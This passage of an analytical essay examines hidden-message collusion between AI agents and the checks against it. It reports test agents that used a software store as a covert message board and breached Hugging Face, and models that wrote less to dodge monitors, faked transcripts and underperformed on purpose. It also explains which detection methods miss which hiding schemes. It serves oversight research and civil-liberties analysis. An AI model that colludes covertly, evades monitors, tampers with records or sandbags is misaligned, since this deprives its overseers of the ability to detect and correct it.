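| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in the store | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 2 June | A moderator saw the posts on the German wiki | The moderator deleted them, and the agents posted more |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff traced an alert to agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
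| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff investigated an outage caused by the agents' activity | They rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |

The staff on call on 27 June had already recognised what the board was but misjudged how much it mattered, so a better detector would not have helped them.

OpenAI also had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on the ExploitGym tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors it used in its investigation after learning what to look for. But the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing that even a mediocre monitor would probably have flagged something.

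### Only readable collusion gets found

These cases came to light because people could read the messages. Volunteers who search the web for agents' odd names will never find an agent that writes like everyone else. Suppose half of all unauthorised channels between agents are well hidden, and people are a hundred times less likely to find a hidden channel than a readable one. About 99% of the channels they find will then be readable, and if they find 14, there is an 87% chance that all 14 will be readable. That chance would be 100% if no hidden channels existed, so finding only readable channels is very weak evidence of how many hidden ones there are.

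METR's evidence has the same limitation. Most of its transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the readable board, which would have missed any agent that communicated only through hidden messages. An OpenAI researcher also helped METR examine nearly 19 million other entries in the store, and they concluded that these did not look like intentional communication. That was a reasonable check for ordinary messages, but a well-hidden message would not look like communication either.

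This argument shows only that hidden collusion could have gone unnoticed, not that any took place. Evidence of it would probably be easiest to find in the agents' reasoning, where an agent may write about a hidden message even if the message itself looks innocent. OpenAI searched the records of millions of runs, including the agents' reasoning, for misaligned behaviour and found rare cases of agents improvising ways to communicate. Nothing it has published from that search describes steganography. This is stronger evidence than the 14 websites, because the search didn't depend on recognising the hidden message.

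The openness of the July agents is weak evidence about how later ones will behave. Nolan reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations, the reasoning of Astra, a newer model, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Later agents may also have more reason to hide. In the training that led up to July, OpenAI was unknowingly reinforcing unauthorised communication, so agents had little reason to conceal it. The company now trains its models to avoid cheating and to distrust unauthorised instructions. If that training penalises only the collusion it catches, it will favour collusion that nobody notices, as Motwani and colleagues argued in 2024.

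A stronger reason to doubt that hidden text played much part in these cases is that the July agents were not allowed to communicate at all, so even an innocent-looking message would have broken the rules. OpenAI could have caught them without reading any messages, by checking whether agents were creating folders they didn't need. Hidden text is more useful to agents whose job involves writing to each other, like the two in the first section that exchange status reports.

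### What hidden messages would add

Much of what the July agents sent was too large to hide in text. METR identified 5,855 files spread over about a million entries, or roughly 180 entries per file. If each entry held about 180 characters, as in one of METR's examples, the average file was about 24 kilobytes. At the 0.4 bits per token that Fleshman achieved, hiding one such file would take nearly half a million tokens, or about 365,000 words. Agents can write that much, but the volume would probably make their overseers suspicious.

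Hiding an order takes far less text than hiding a file. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Four bits can distinguish 16 agreed signals of this kind, and would fit into a sentence or two of an ordinary status report. Agents could therefore share their tools in advance, or build them separately, and use hidden text only to decide who acts and when.

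If the agents had hidden their messages, both companies would probably still have noticed the damage, but they would have had more trouble explaining it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without having read the message board. Three days later, an alert about unusual use of the store's credentials led OpenAI to its own agents. METR could identify the agents that gave orders because it could read the orders. Without them, it would have seen hundreds of agents attack the same company within hours and would have had to guess which ones were giving the orders.

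Hidden messages would do more to conceal harm that leaves no other trace. If agents quietly pass each other the answers to a test, their scores go up and nothing breaks. The company then believes its model is more capable than it is, or safer than it is if the test measures safety. The German wiki was a case of this kind, and outsiders discovered it because the answers were on a public page.

The same problem arises when one AI system checks another's work. A model that submits unsafe code could include a hidden request for approval, and another copy of the model reviewing the code might grant it. Anyone reading the exchange would see an ordinary submission and a favourable review. METR faced a version of this risk when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that other copies of Sol had helped to produce. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have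 noticed.

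## Which checks on AI text would also work on human writing

An overseer who suspects two AI agents of passing hidden messages can examine the text or the model that wrote it. A *check on the text alone* needs only the finished message, so a censor who obtains such a check can use it on anybody's messages. A *check at the source* needs control of the model that wrote the message, or its settings or records, so it can't be used on a message that a person typed. Some checks fall between the two because they use information about where messages go, how people or agents act on them, or which company's software produced them.

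### A second model as reader

The simplest check is to give each message to another language model and ask whether anything looks odd. The second model may detect an acrostic, a string of meaningless numbers, or a remark unrelated to the task. The overseer doesn't need to know the code or have examples of it.

Such a reader is fairly good at catching improvised codes. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reports that leading models could not normally hide even a short message from a monitor. They could when they had a scratchpad that the monitor didn't read and had agreed on an encoding scheme. Many working agents keep a notes file, so this check works only if the overseer reads the notes as well.

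Readers also catch more when the sender is clumsy, and no reader can find a message hidden by a provably secure method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote a conference recap while smuggling out confidential quarterly figures. GPT-6 Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous coded comments in the page's source. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used acrostics, image metadata and captions, and a monitor that read only the models' actions and output caught Sol less often than Astra.

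Companies already use this kind of check on people. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its model Claude assess each conversation right after replying to the user. Claude reports whether the request might be harmful, the kind of harm, and how urgently a human should review it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

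The aim is to catch people who misuse Claude, such as hackers, but a censor could change the instruction to ask about coded criticism of the government. A language model could probably work out many homophones and emoji codes from context, so this check threatens users of public codes like "river crab" more than users of steganography. Anthropic's version needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation, while a censor would have to run a model over every message. The base-rate problem also applies here, since a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 flags from a million innocent conversations.

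### Statistical steganalysis

Steganalysis usually relies on statistics rather than a reader's judgement. A researcher trains a program on examples of cover text and stegotext to tell them apart. The program can detect patterns too faint for a reader to notice, such as the slight shortage of common words in the two-token example, but it needs good examples of both kinds of text.

Even good examples don't help against a provably secure method, and Fleshman's detectors did little better than chance against STEALTH. Sometimes good examples aren't available. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the classical methods need a known distribution of innocent text, and argue that nobody can supply one for the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

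Checks on human writing face a similar problem, since an unexpected word may only mean that the writer is tired or grew up in another region. But a censor with years of the journalist's chats could compare the wedding message with her earlier ones and notice that she has begun to write like a chatbot. The change wouldn't prove she was hiding anything, but it might be enough to get her phone searched.

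Yan and colleagues count 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 methods of detecting them. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods all date from 2019 or 2020, and few detectors so far use large language models. The usual test material comes from collections of film reviews, tweets and news articles, which are mostly human writing but don't include known examples of messages that people hid in their own words.

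A detector trained to distinguish human film reviews from machine-written stegotext may simply learn to recognise machine writing. It could still score 99% in the laboratory, but on a platform where chatbots write a tenth of the innocent messages, it would flag about a tenth of all messages.

Researchers could test whether a detector trained on AI text works on people by asking volunteers to hide messages in their own writing and mixing these with ordinary messages. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so it is still a guess that a detector built for AI agents would expose dissidents who make up their own codes. The fear is well founded for dissidents who hide messages with a language model, at least if the method has flaws.

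### What steganalysis research is for

Detecting hidden messages can help stop malicious communication, but it can also help repressive governments find dissidents. The research papers mostly present detection as a defence. Yan and colleagues introduce steganography as a way to communicate in repressive places that block encrypted traffic. They call it dual-use, because it can protect privacy or enable malicious communication, and describe detection as an essential countermeasure, particularly where security is critical.

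Researchers choose what to publish based partly on which use worries them. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for colluding agents. To limit misuse, Ghanem promises to release the detection tools openly but withhold the strongest attack methods. This is sensible if the people most likely to misuse the work are those hiding messages, but if they are censors, the detector is more dangerous to release than the attack methods.

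It is harder to tell who pays for this research. Yan and colleagues group detectors by the type of model they use, which doesn't reveal who funded them. Defence institutions employ some of the people who develop ways to hide messages, including Fleshman at West Point and Strohmeier at armasuisse, so at least some of these institutions are probably interested in detection too. But a censor can download a published detector no matter who paid for it, so the funding probably matters less to a dissident than whether the detector is public and works.

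### Rewriting messages in transit

An overseer can destroy many hidden messages without finding them. Software uses a language model to paraphrase each message before delivering it. If the sender hid a bit in the choice between "moved" and "postponed", the model chooses the word again and the bit is lost. The overseer doesn't accuse anyone, so there are no false alarms to investigate.

But a rewriter is meant to preserve meaning, so a message hidden in the meaning survives. An agent that reports five bugs can list them in 120 orders, so the order alone can carry almost 7 bits, more than enough for an agreed signal. The rewriter could also shuffle the list, but only if the order doesn't matter to whoever fixes the bugs. Numbers, file names and program code are good places to hide messages too, because they usually have to arrive unchanged.

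Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in Plain Text* that models can learn to collude through hidden messages when their training rewards are badly designed, even if nobody intends it. Neither monitoring the models' outputs nor paraphrasing their messages fully stopped them. Perry's team, as described earlier, designed methods to survive changes to the text. Rewriting therefore reduces how much agents can hide, but an overseer who relies on it needs to estimate how much still gets through. One way is to build the strongest hiding schemes possible, rewrite their output, and count how many bits the receiver can still read. That estimate could be too low, because a scheme nobody has thought of might get more through.

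Rewriting can also remove hidden messages from human writing. The postal censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" was using a version of this method, and any platform that can read its users' messages could now do the same automatically. This would do much more harm to people than to agents. A company loses little if one agent's status report reaches another in slightly different words. But a person may be apologising, joking, or recording exactly what a police officer told her, and the rewriter would replace her words with others.

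### Re-running the model

A company that runs its own models can record the random number that picks each token. A checker can then rerun the model with the same prompt and random numbers to see whether it produces the same text.

Suppose an agent's report has reached the words "The tests have". The model gives "passed" a probability of 0.5, "finished" 0.3 and "succeeded" 0.2. Between 0 and 1, "passed" covers the numbers up to 0.5, "finished" those from 0.5 to 0.8, and "succeeded" the rest. The recorded random number is 0.62, so the next word should be "finished". If the report has "succeeded" instead, the word was chosen some other way. Someone who had only the report couldn't tell, because all three words are ordinary.

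The checker has to allow for small differences between computers. If the checker's computer gives "passed" a probability of 0.49, a recorded number of 0.495 will lead it to expect "finished", even though "passed" was the correct output on the agent's computer. More than 98% of tokens match exactly across different chips and software, and almost all the rest are close calls between a few candidates. The checker can therefore accept a mismatch near a boundary and treat any other as suspicious.

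This leaves little room to hide anything in the random choices. With Fleshman's method, a text of 640 tokens can hide 256 bits. If 2% of those tokens are close calls between two words, someone who tampered only with the close calls could hide at most about 13 bits, which is too few for a name but enough for a 4-bit order.

Checking also takes fairly little computation. A model can process a finished text 3 to 10 times faster than it could write it, and the company needs to check only a sample. Sampling works well against large leaks. If 1,000 messages carry pieces of a stolen file and the company checks one message in 100 at random, the chance that it misses all of them is less than 1 in 20,000. But if only one message carries an order, the company has a 99% chance of missing it.

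More seriously, re-running the model tests only whether the software picked tokens according to the model's probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. If a model is writing an acrostic, it gives higher probabilities to words with the right initials, and the second run will reproduce the acrostic exactly. Every one of Sol's acrostics would have passed. So would the output of an agent that had another program write the stegotext and then copied it out, unless the company checked that program too. The check therefore works best against provably secure methods, which hide messages in the random choices, and worst against home-made codes, which a second model is more likely to notice.

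Outsiders, such as regulators or customers, can't easily repeat the check because they don't have the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) partly solves this with a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, which can reveal that a provider has secretly changed the model or the prompt. In principle, a provider could instead give a mathematical proof that it ran the model correctly, without revealing anything else. But *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that producing this proof is still thousands of times slower than running the model.

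A censor can't use this check on a person who types her own messages, because there is no model to re-run and no random numbers to compare. The journalist who hides her message with a language model has the model and the random numbers on her laptop, but police who have her laptop and key can just decode the message. A government could extend the check to all lawful AI-written text by banning private models and making every AI service record its random numbers.

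### Reading the model's reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the most useful checks at the source, but it has become less reliable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

OpenAI tested monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and output, or the whole record. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, and monitors that read the whole record generally did too. Monitors that read only the actions and output did better, partly because Astra hid the quarterly figures clumsily. The decline was mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes none, and the gap was much smaller when it wrote at length.

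Astra is also better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time, Sol 16%, and the older GPT-5.5 less than 2%. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra that the monitor existed. Astra then wrote much less, without any instruction to hide, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, though a monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every one.

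Reading actions doesn't help when the misbehaviour looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose and to avoid detection. The reasoning monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which reads the whole record, caught almost none from either model.

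OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning inside unrelated text. It asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems during a coding job and hide the answers in the code. The problems were hard enough to take Astra at least 1,000 tokens, and a monitor that looked for unrelated maths detected it every time. Agents like Astra would therefore have trouble disguising a long plan while working it out. But an agreed signal takes almost no working out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that Astra could do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning. Astra solved maths competition problems 31 minutes long half the time, while Sol reached that success rate only on problems less than 4 minutes long.

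Agents may also tamper with the record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites METR's finding that the agents in the July attack researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR assessed contained successful fakery, all of it small-scale.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that in a year, reading the reasoning will very probably no longer serve its present purpose. OpenAI is less pessimistic, saying that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits and received about half as many serious flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But a less revealing record would also produce fewer flags, and OpenAI itself says that people should consider the limits of its monitoring when reading its results. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring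 techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade.

The closest thing people leave to such a record of their thoughts is their drafts, notes and search histories, which the police can find by searching a phone. But a person who asks an AI service for help also appears in the service's records. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, so a system meant to watch the model also reads customers' requests. If companies respond to the decline in written reasoning by reading everything else more closely, they will also read more of what people write.

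### Reading the model's internal activity

Companies can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to compute the probabilities of the next token. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that Anthropic's need to inspect activations has become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.2 as examples.

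One approach is to train a small program, called a probe, to recognise a particular pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task. But a probe finds only what it was trained to find, so researchers would need examples of hidden messages to train one for collusion.

A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information from the activation. Anthropic used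 the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On one coding benchmark, the translations pointed to this belief in 26% of problems, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The same article warns that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the model they come from, so auditors should confirm them by other means. It also warns against rewarding models for activations whose descriptions look harmless, since the models might then learn only to make the descriptions look harmless. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's report on the July attack or in OpenAI's, so neither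 investigation seems to have used this check.

Whether inspecting a model's activations could expose a hidden message depends on how the agent hid it. If a model composes an acrostic itself, its activations must contain information about the acrostic, because they determine how likely it is to choose each word. But with Meteor or STEALTH, the message affects only the random choices. The model computes its probabilities as it would for the same words without a hidden message, so its activations contain no trace of one. An overseer would need to re-run the model to detect the message.

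People have no activations to read, but a censor could run someone's message through a model and translate the model's activations. Anthropic has released code and trained translators for popular open models. The translations would show what the model infers from the message, which may be more than a casual reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translations revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. But a model without the key can't infer a well-hidden message, so translating its activations wouldn't reveal one.

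### Restricting and logging where agents write

If OpenAI had made its software store read-only, the agents could not have created the July message board, however well they disguised their messages. Promptly checking a log of new folders would at least have revealed the board.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its rules for using Astra internally include stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job. It paused work that didn't comply. These measures help less with agents that have to write to each other to do their work. An overseer can confine them to one channel and log everything, but a well-hidden message will still get through.

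The same measure applied to people is an allowlist, like those in Iran and Russia. It doesn't depend on who wrote a message or how. But a company can decide in advance what an agent needs to write, because it assigned the task. A government has to decide whom its citizens need to talk to and about what, and any choice it makes will block a lot of harmless speech.

### Inferring collusion from behaviour

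If agents act on hidden messages, their actions may reveal that they are coordinating. Suppose three suppliers' agents bid for contracts and win in strict rotation for 12 rounds. If each agent had an equal chance of winning every round, this would happen about one time in 89,000, so the buyer can suspect a deal without finding the message that arranged it.

Ghanem proposes a detector for cases in which agents belong to different companies and nobody can look inside all the models. It tests whether what the agents write is statistically linked to who wins. It then shuffles the agents' identities in the records many times and checks whether the real pattern stands out from the shuffled ones. It also looks for unusual wording, timing and tool use. Colluding agents would have to hide all these signals at once. To limit false alarms, Ghanem sets the threshold using cases without collusion, so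 that the detector flags at most 1% or 0.1% of them.

Ghanem labels the paper's results as placeholders, so it has no measured detection rate yet. Under its theory, no such test can distinguish agents who communicate slowly enough from innocent ones. Ghanem also expects current methods to miss most messages that agents spread over several sessions. Some behaviour that looks coordinated is innocent, because copies of the same model tend to respond alike to the same situation. A hundred of them may do the same thing within minutes without communicating.

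This check carries over easily to people because a censor can already see what they do, though not what they think. The censor can trace a social network from records of who contacted whom, who moved where, and who acted next. Even perfect steganography offers no protection against this. If the journalist's editor publishes the dead man's name an hour after each chat about a wedding, the police don't need to decode the chat to connect the two. They may also arrest people who turned up at the same protest only because they had read the same news.

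### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a company puts in its model's output so it can recognise the text later. It can work almost exactly like STEALTH, except that the random numbers depend on the key, not a message. Anyone with the key can check whether the tokens in a text match those numbers more often than they would by chance.

A watermark can show where a text came from, but not whether it contains a hidden message from somebody else. The researchers who found the posts on the German wiki had to rely on clues such as account names. If OpenAI had watermarked its agents' writing, it could have confirmed which posts they wrote, whatever names they used. Ghanem suggests that companies add such watermarks voluntarily, but notes that paraphrasing can defeat detectors of AI text. An overseer who rewrites agents' messages in transit might also erase the company's watermark.

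A watermark can identify a user as well as a model. A 32-bit number can distinguish more than 4 billion accounts, and encoding one at STEALTH's rate would take about 90 to 130 words. An AI service could therefore hide a customer's account number in a single paragraph, much as Thatcher's word processors marked cabinet documents. A government that obtained the key could trace an anonymous pamphlet to whoever asked the service to write it.

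The journalist can avoid this by writing her own text or running her own model. But in a country where the law requires AI text to carry a mark, unmarked text that reads like a chatbot's could attract attention.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it tends to miss | Could a censor use it on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model as reader | The text | Provably secure stegotext | Yes, and companies already read users' chats this way |
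| Statistical steganalysis | The text, plus good examples of cover text and stegotext | Provably secure stegotext | Yes for flawed methods that use a language model; untested on codes people make up |
| Rewriting in transit | The power to alter messages | Messages in the meaning, order or numbers | Yes, but it changes what people say |
| Re-running the model | The model, the prompt and the recorded random numbers | Codes the model composes itself | No |
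| Reading the model's reasoning | The model's records | Plans the model doesn't write down | No, but the records include what users ask for |
| Reading internal activity | The running model | Messages hidden only in the random choices | No, though it can reveal what a model infers about a user |
| Restricting and logging | Control of where agents can write | Messages in permitted channels | Yes, as an allowlist |
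| Inferring collusion from behaviour | Records of who did what and when | Slow signals and messages spread over many sessions | Yes, by tracing social networks |
| Watermarks | Control of the writing software, and the key | Reworded text and text from unmarked models | Only on text they produce with a marked service |

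## When filters and wiretaps spread beyond their first purpose

A censor could apply several of the checks in the previous section to people's messages. Past filters and wiretaps give some idea of whether this would happen. Critics of monitoring often predict *function creep*, in which a system built for one purpose is used for others. Supporters reply that the law can limit a system to its original purpose.

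Equipment, legal powers and justifications can spread together or separately. Equipment spreads when its owner finds a new use for it or someone else gets hold of it. A legal power spreads when a legislature or court extends it to new material or new people. A justification spreads when a government uses an accepted reason, such as protecting children, to defend a system that also serves another purpose.

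### Russia's child-protection list

On 1 November 2012 Russia began requiring internet providers to block the sites on a national register, under a law the government presented as child protection. Officials could add sites with child sexual abuse images, information about drugs or information about suicide methods without going to court. From the start, the register could also include anything else that a Russian court ruled illegal to distribute.

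A second law, in force from 1 February 2014, let the prosecutor general order sites blocked immediately if they called for riots, extremism or unauthorised protests. On 13 March, three days before the referendum that Russia staged in Crimea, the authorities blocked the opposition news sites Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and Ezhednevny Zhurnal, as well as the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

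The change took 16 months and needed little engineering, because providers already had blocking equipment and took instructions from the state regulator. The new law added a category of content to block and an official who could order the blocking. The news sites had trouble contesting the orders because prosecutors didn't tell them which pages were illegal. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, but not until 2020.

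The government may have planned this expansion from the start. Critics argued in 2012 that child protection was a pretext, and Russian-language Wikipedia closed for a day that July in protest. If they were right, the government used two laws to get the system it already wanted. A stricter purpose limit in the first law would have done little to restrain a government that could pass a second one.

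### Cleanfeed and Newzbin2

In Britain, a filter took on a second purpose more slowly, and through public court proceedings. BT, the country's largest internet provider, introduced Cleanfeed in 2004 to block web pages that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had identified as showing child sexual abuse. Cleanfeed checked the address of each site a customer visited against a list of suspect addresses. It let most traffic through and sent the rest to a second machine, which checked the exact page against the Foundation's list. BT could therefore block one page of a large site without closely inspecting everyone's traffic.

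Film studios then asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios in July 2011 and made the order that October. He noted that BT already used the technology for another purpose, and that BT accepted the block was feasible and did not claim it would cost too much. BT had lost some of its best arguments against blocking other material because it had already built a filter for child abuse images. In 2014 the same judge extended blocking to sites selling counterfeit luxury goods, although Parliament had not passed a law specifically allowing courts to block sites for trademark infringement.

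The equipment spread to new uses, and the legal power followed. The Foundation's list kept its original purpose, and copyright holders needed court orders. Each extension required a claimant, a public hearing and a named target, so it was slow and easy to see.

Mistakes on the secret list were harder to see. In December 2008 the Foundation listed a Wikipedia article because it showed a 1976 rock album cover with a photograph of a naked girl. Several providers' filters then routed their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few machines, which stopped many people in Britain from editing the site. The Foundation removed the article from its list after four days. People noticed the mistake quickly because so many used Wikipedia, and one about an obscure site could have lasted much longer.

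### Wiretaps in Greece and Iran

Many governments require phone companies to build a tapping function into their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. From about August 2004 to March 2005, intruders used this function to tap more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. They altered the software in the network's Ericsson switches, the computers that connect calls, so that the switches copied the targets' conversations to 14 prepaid phones.

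Vodafone had received the tapping function in a software update but had not bought the companion program that keeps track of authorised taps. Its switches could therefore tap phones, but it had no system for checking the taps against warrants. The spying came to light after the intruders installed a faulty update to their own program in January 2005. Text messages began to fail, and Ericsson investigated. Vodafone then removed the intruders' program, which made it harder for the authorities to trace them.

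In this case, the equipment alone made the new use possible, without a change in the law or an official's approval. A similar risk remained 20 years later. In November 2024 the US government confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied some of the information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

A manufacturer can also sell wiretapping equipment openly. In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks supplied Iran's state phone company with a monitoring centre. When the sale drew wide attention during the protests of June 2009, the company replied that it had provided a standard system for tapping local calls, not tools for monitoring or censoring the internet. Even if that is right, "lawful interception" covers whatever the buyer's law allows, and Nokia Siemens could not ensure that independent judges would decide whom Iran tapped. In 2010 one of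 its executives conceded to the European Parliament that the company should have understood the issues in Iran better beforehand.

### Filters built for offices and internet providers

Some censorship equipment began as an ordinary business product. Blue Coat, an American company, sold devices that let employers block malware and keep staff off certain websites. In October 2011 the activist group Telecomix published logs from Blue Coat devices that were filtering the internet in Syria, where the government was violently suppressing an uprising. Blue Coat acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were in Syria. It had shipped them to a distributor in Dubai, believing they were going to a ministry in Iraq. Turning an office filter into a national one mostly meant installing it where a country's traffic passes and changing its list of blocked sites.

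Sandvine, a Canadian company now called AppLogic Networks, made equipment for managing internet traffic, for example to stop heavy file sharing from slowing everyone else's connection. The equipment has to recognise types of traffic to do this, so it can block a news site or a VPN as easily as it slows a download. Belarus used Sandvine's products to block websites during its disputed presidential election in August 2020, and Sandvine cancelled the contract the next month. In February 2024 the United States put the company on a sanctions list for enabling censorship and mass monitoring. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company had left several dozen countries and promised to focus on democracies.

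### Pakistan after Sandvine

Pakistan's national firewall, the Web Monitoring System, outlasted its first supplier, Sandvine, which won the contract in 2018 in a deal that press reports valued at $18.5 million. One of the telecom regulator's official purposes was to catch "grey traffic", international phone calls routed to avoid licensed operators and their fees. The regulator also wanted to block unlawful content, which in Pakistan includes blasphemy and pornography.

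Sandvine left in 2023. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* attributes this to pressure from US sanctions, but the United States did not list Sandvine until 2024, so public scrutiny or the threat of sanctions is a more likely cause.

Geedge Networks, the Chinese company behind the leaked reports on Xinjiang's internet traffic, took over the same year. According to Global Voices, Geedge built on Sandvine's hardware and made the system better at tracking traffic and at finding and blocking circumvention tools. AppLogic responded that it had not been aware of Geedge, and that any hardware Geedge reused was off-the-shelf equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine.

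Both accounts could be true. If the hardware was ordinary, its location was probably more valuable than the machines. Pakistan already had equipment at the points its internet traffic passes through, and operators who were used to running it. A new supplier could build on this setup by adding its own software and equipment.

Geedge relied on other companies too. *Pakistan*, a summary of the investigation that exposed the arrangement, names components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. Thales, whose product manages software licences, responded that Geedge's software could work without it. Lantern, a website that collects findings from the leaked files, reports that inspection equipment from the Chinese company Huawei was running at the same sites. It also describes a feature of Geedge's product that extracts senders' and recipients' addresses from emails, which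 hiding a message in an email's wording would not prevent.

In 2024 the campaign group Access Now counted 21 internet shutdowns in Pakistan. The regulator acknowledged more than 100,000 cases of blocked content, for reasons that included morality, national security and incitement to hatred. These figures do not measure how much Geedge's equipment contributed, because operators can also block sites and cut connections in other ways.

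Lantern concludes that when Western suppliers leave under pressure, Chinese ones replace them. This happened in Pakistan, but one case cannot show what would have happened if Sandvine had stayed. Sandvine's departure may still have delayed Pakistan or raised the country's costs.

### What the Geedge leak shows

Outsiders know about Geedge's role in Pakistan because more than 100,000 of its internal documents leaked. The investigators included four newsrooms, Amnesty International, the Tor Project and the research group InterSecLab (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). They published their findings in September 2025 after nearly a year of work. On 11 September the activist group Enlace Hacktivista released 572 GiB of files from Geedge and from MESA Lab, a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

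The leak is less revealing than that figure suggests. *Geedge Cases*, by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, reports that 463 GiB, about four-fifths of the total, was a repository of Linux software packages. The remaining 109 GiB or so contained source code, internal documents and records of technical problems. Lists of what customers had chosen to block were rare, because they were sensitive customer data.

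Researchers extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the files and tested them from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. About 319,000, or less than 5%, were blocked in at least one country. A site's presence in the leak is therefore weak evidence that any government wanted to block it. Many of the names seem to come from recorded network traffic or from lists of popular sites that the company used for research.

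The leak is much better evidence of who Geedge's customers were. InterSecLab identified four foreign governments and a fifth whose country it could not determine:

| Customer | Geedge's work began | What investigators reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2018 | The company's first foreign government client |
| Ethiopia | About 2021 | The government used the system to detect and respond to unrest after war began in Tigray |
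| Pakistan | 2023 | Geedge took over from Sandvine |
| Myanmar | 2023 | Geedge helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp |
| An unidentified country | Unknown | The documents used only a code name |

A government without the engineers to build a national firewall can now buy one. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. Slides presented at the IETF, an internet standards body, cite a speech in which Fang linked the company to China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment. According to the slides, another Chinese firm had already exported firewall technology to Venezuela. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes how developers broke China's domestic system into components they could sell separately.

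Work done for one customer may also benefit others. According to Lantern, Geedge developed a way to find the servers that the circumvention tool Psiphon used in Myanmar, then tested the method for Ethiopia. Geedge had not fully deployed it there when the files leaked. Features built for Xinjiang were also due to reach foreign clients. If a company like this acquired a detector for hidden messages, it could offer the detector to several governments at once.

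Inside China, the files show how one system can serve several purposes. A 2021 document describes Geedge's software on a mobile network in the city of Quanzhou, with rules covering allowed and blocked sites, fraudulent apps, gambling, prostitution and downloads of Android apps. Another project, in Jiangsu province, was developing a system to detect scams. Many people would support an anti-fraud filter, but an official could use this software to block a newspaper by adding it to the same set of rules. In Xinjiang, Geedge was also testing software that maps a person's relationships from contacts, online groups and the sites they visit.

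### Two systems that never went into wide use

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of each chip's key and release it only with legal authorisation. Use was voluntary, so the plan depended on people choosing to buy phones that the government could tap.

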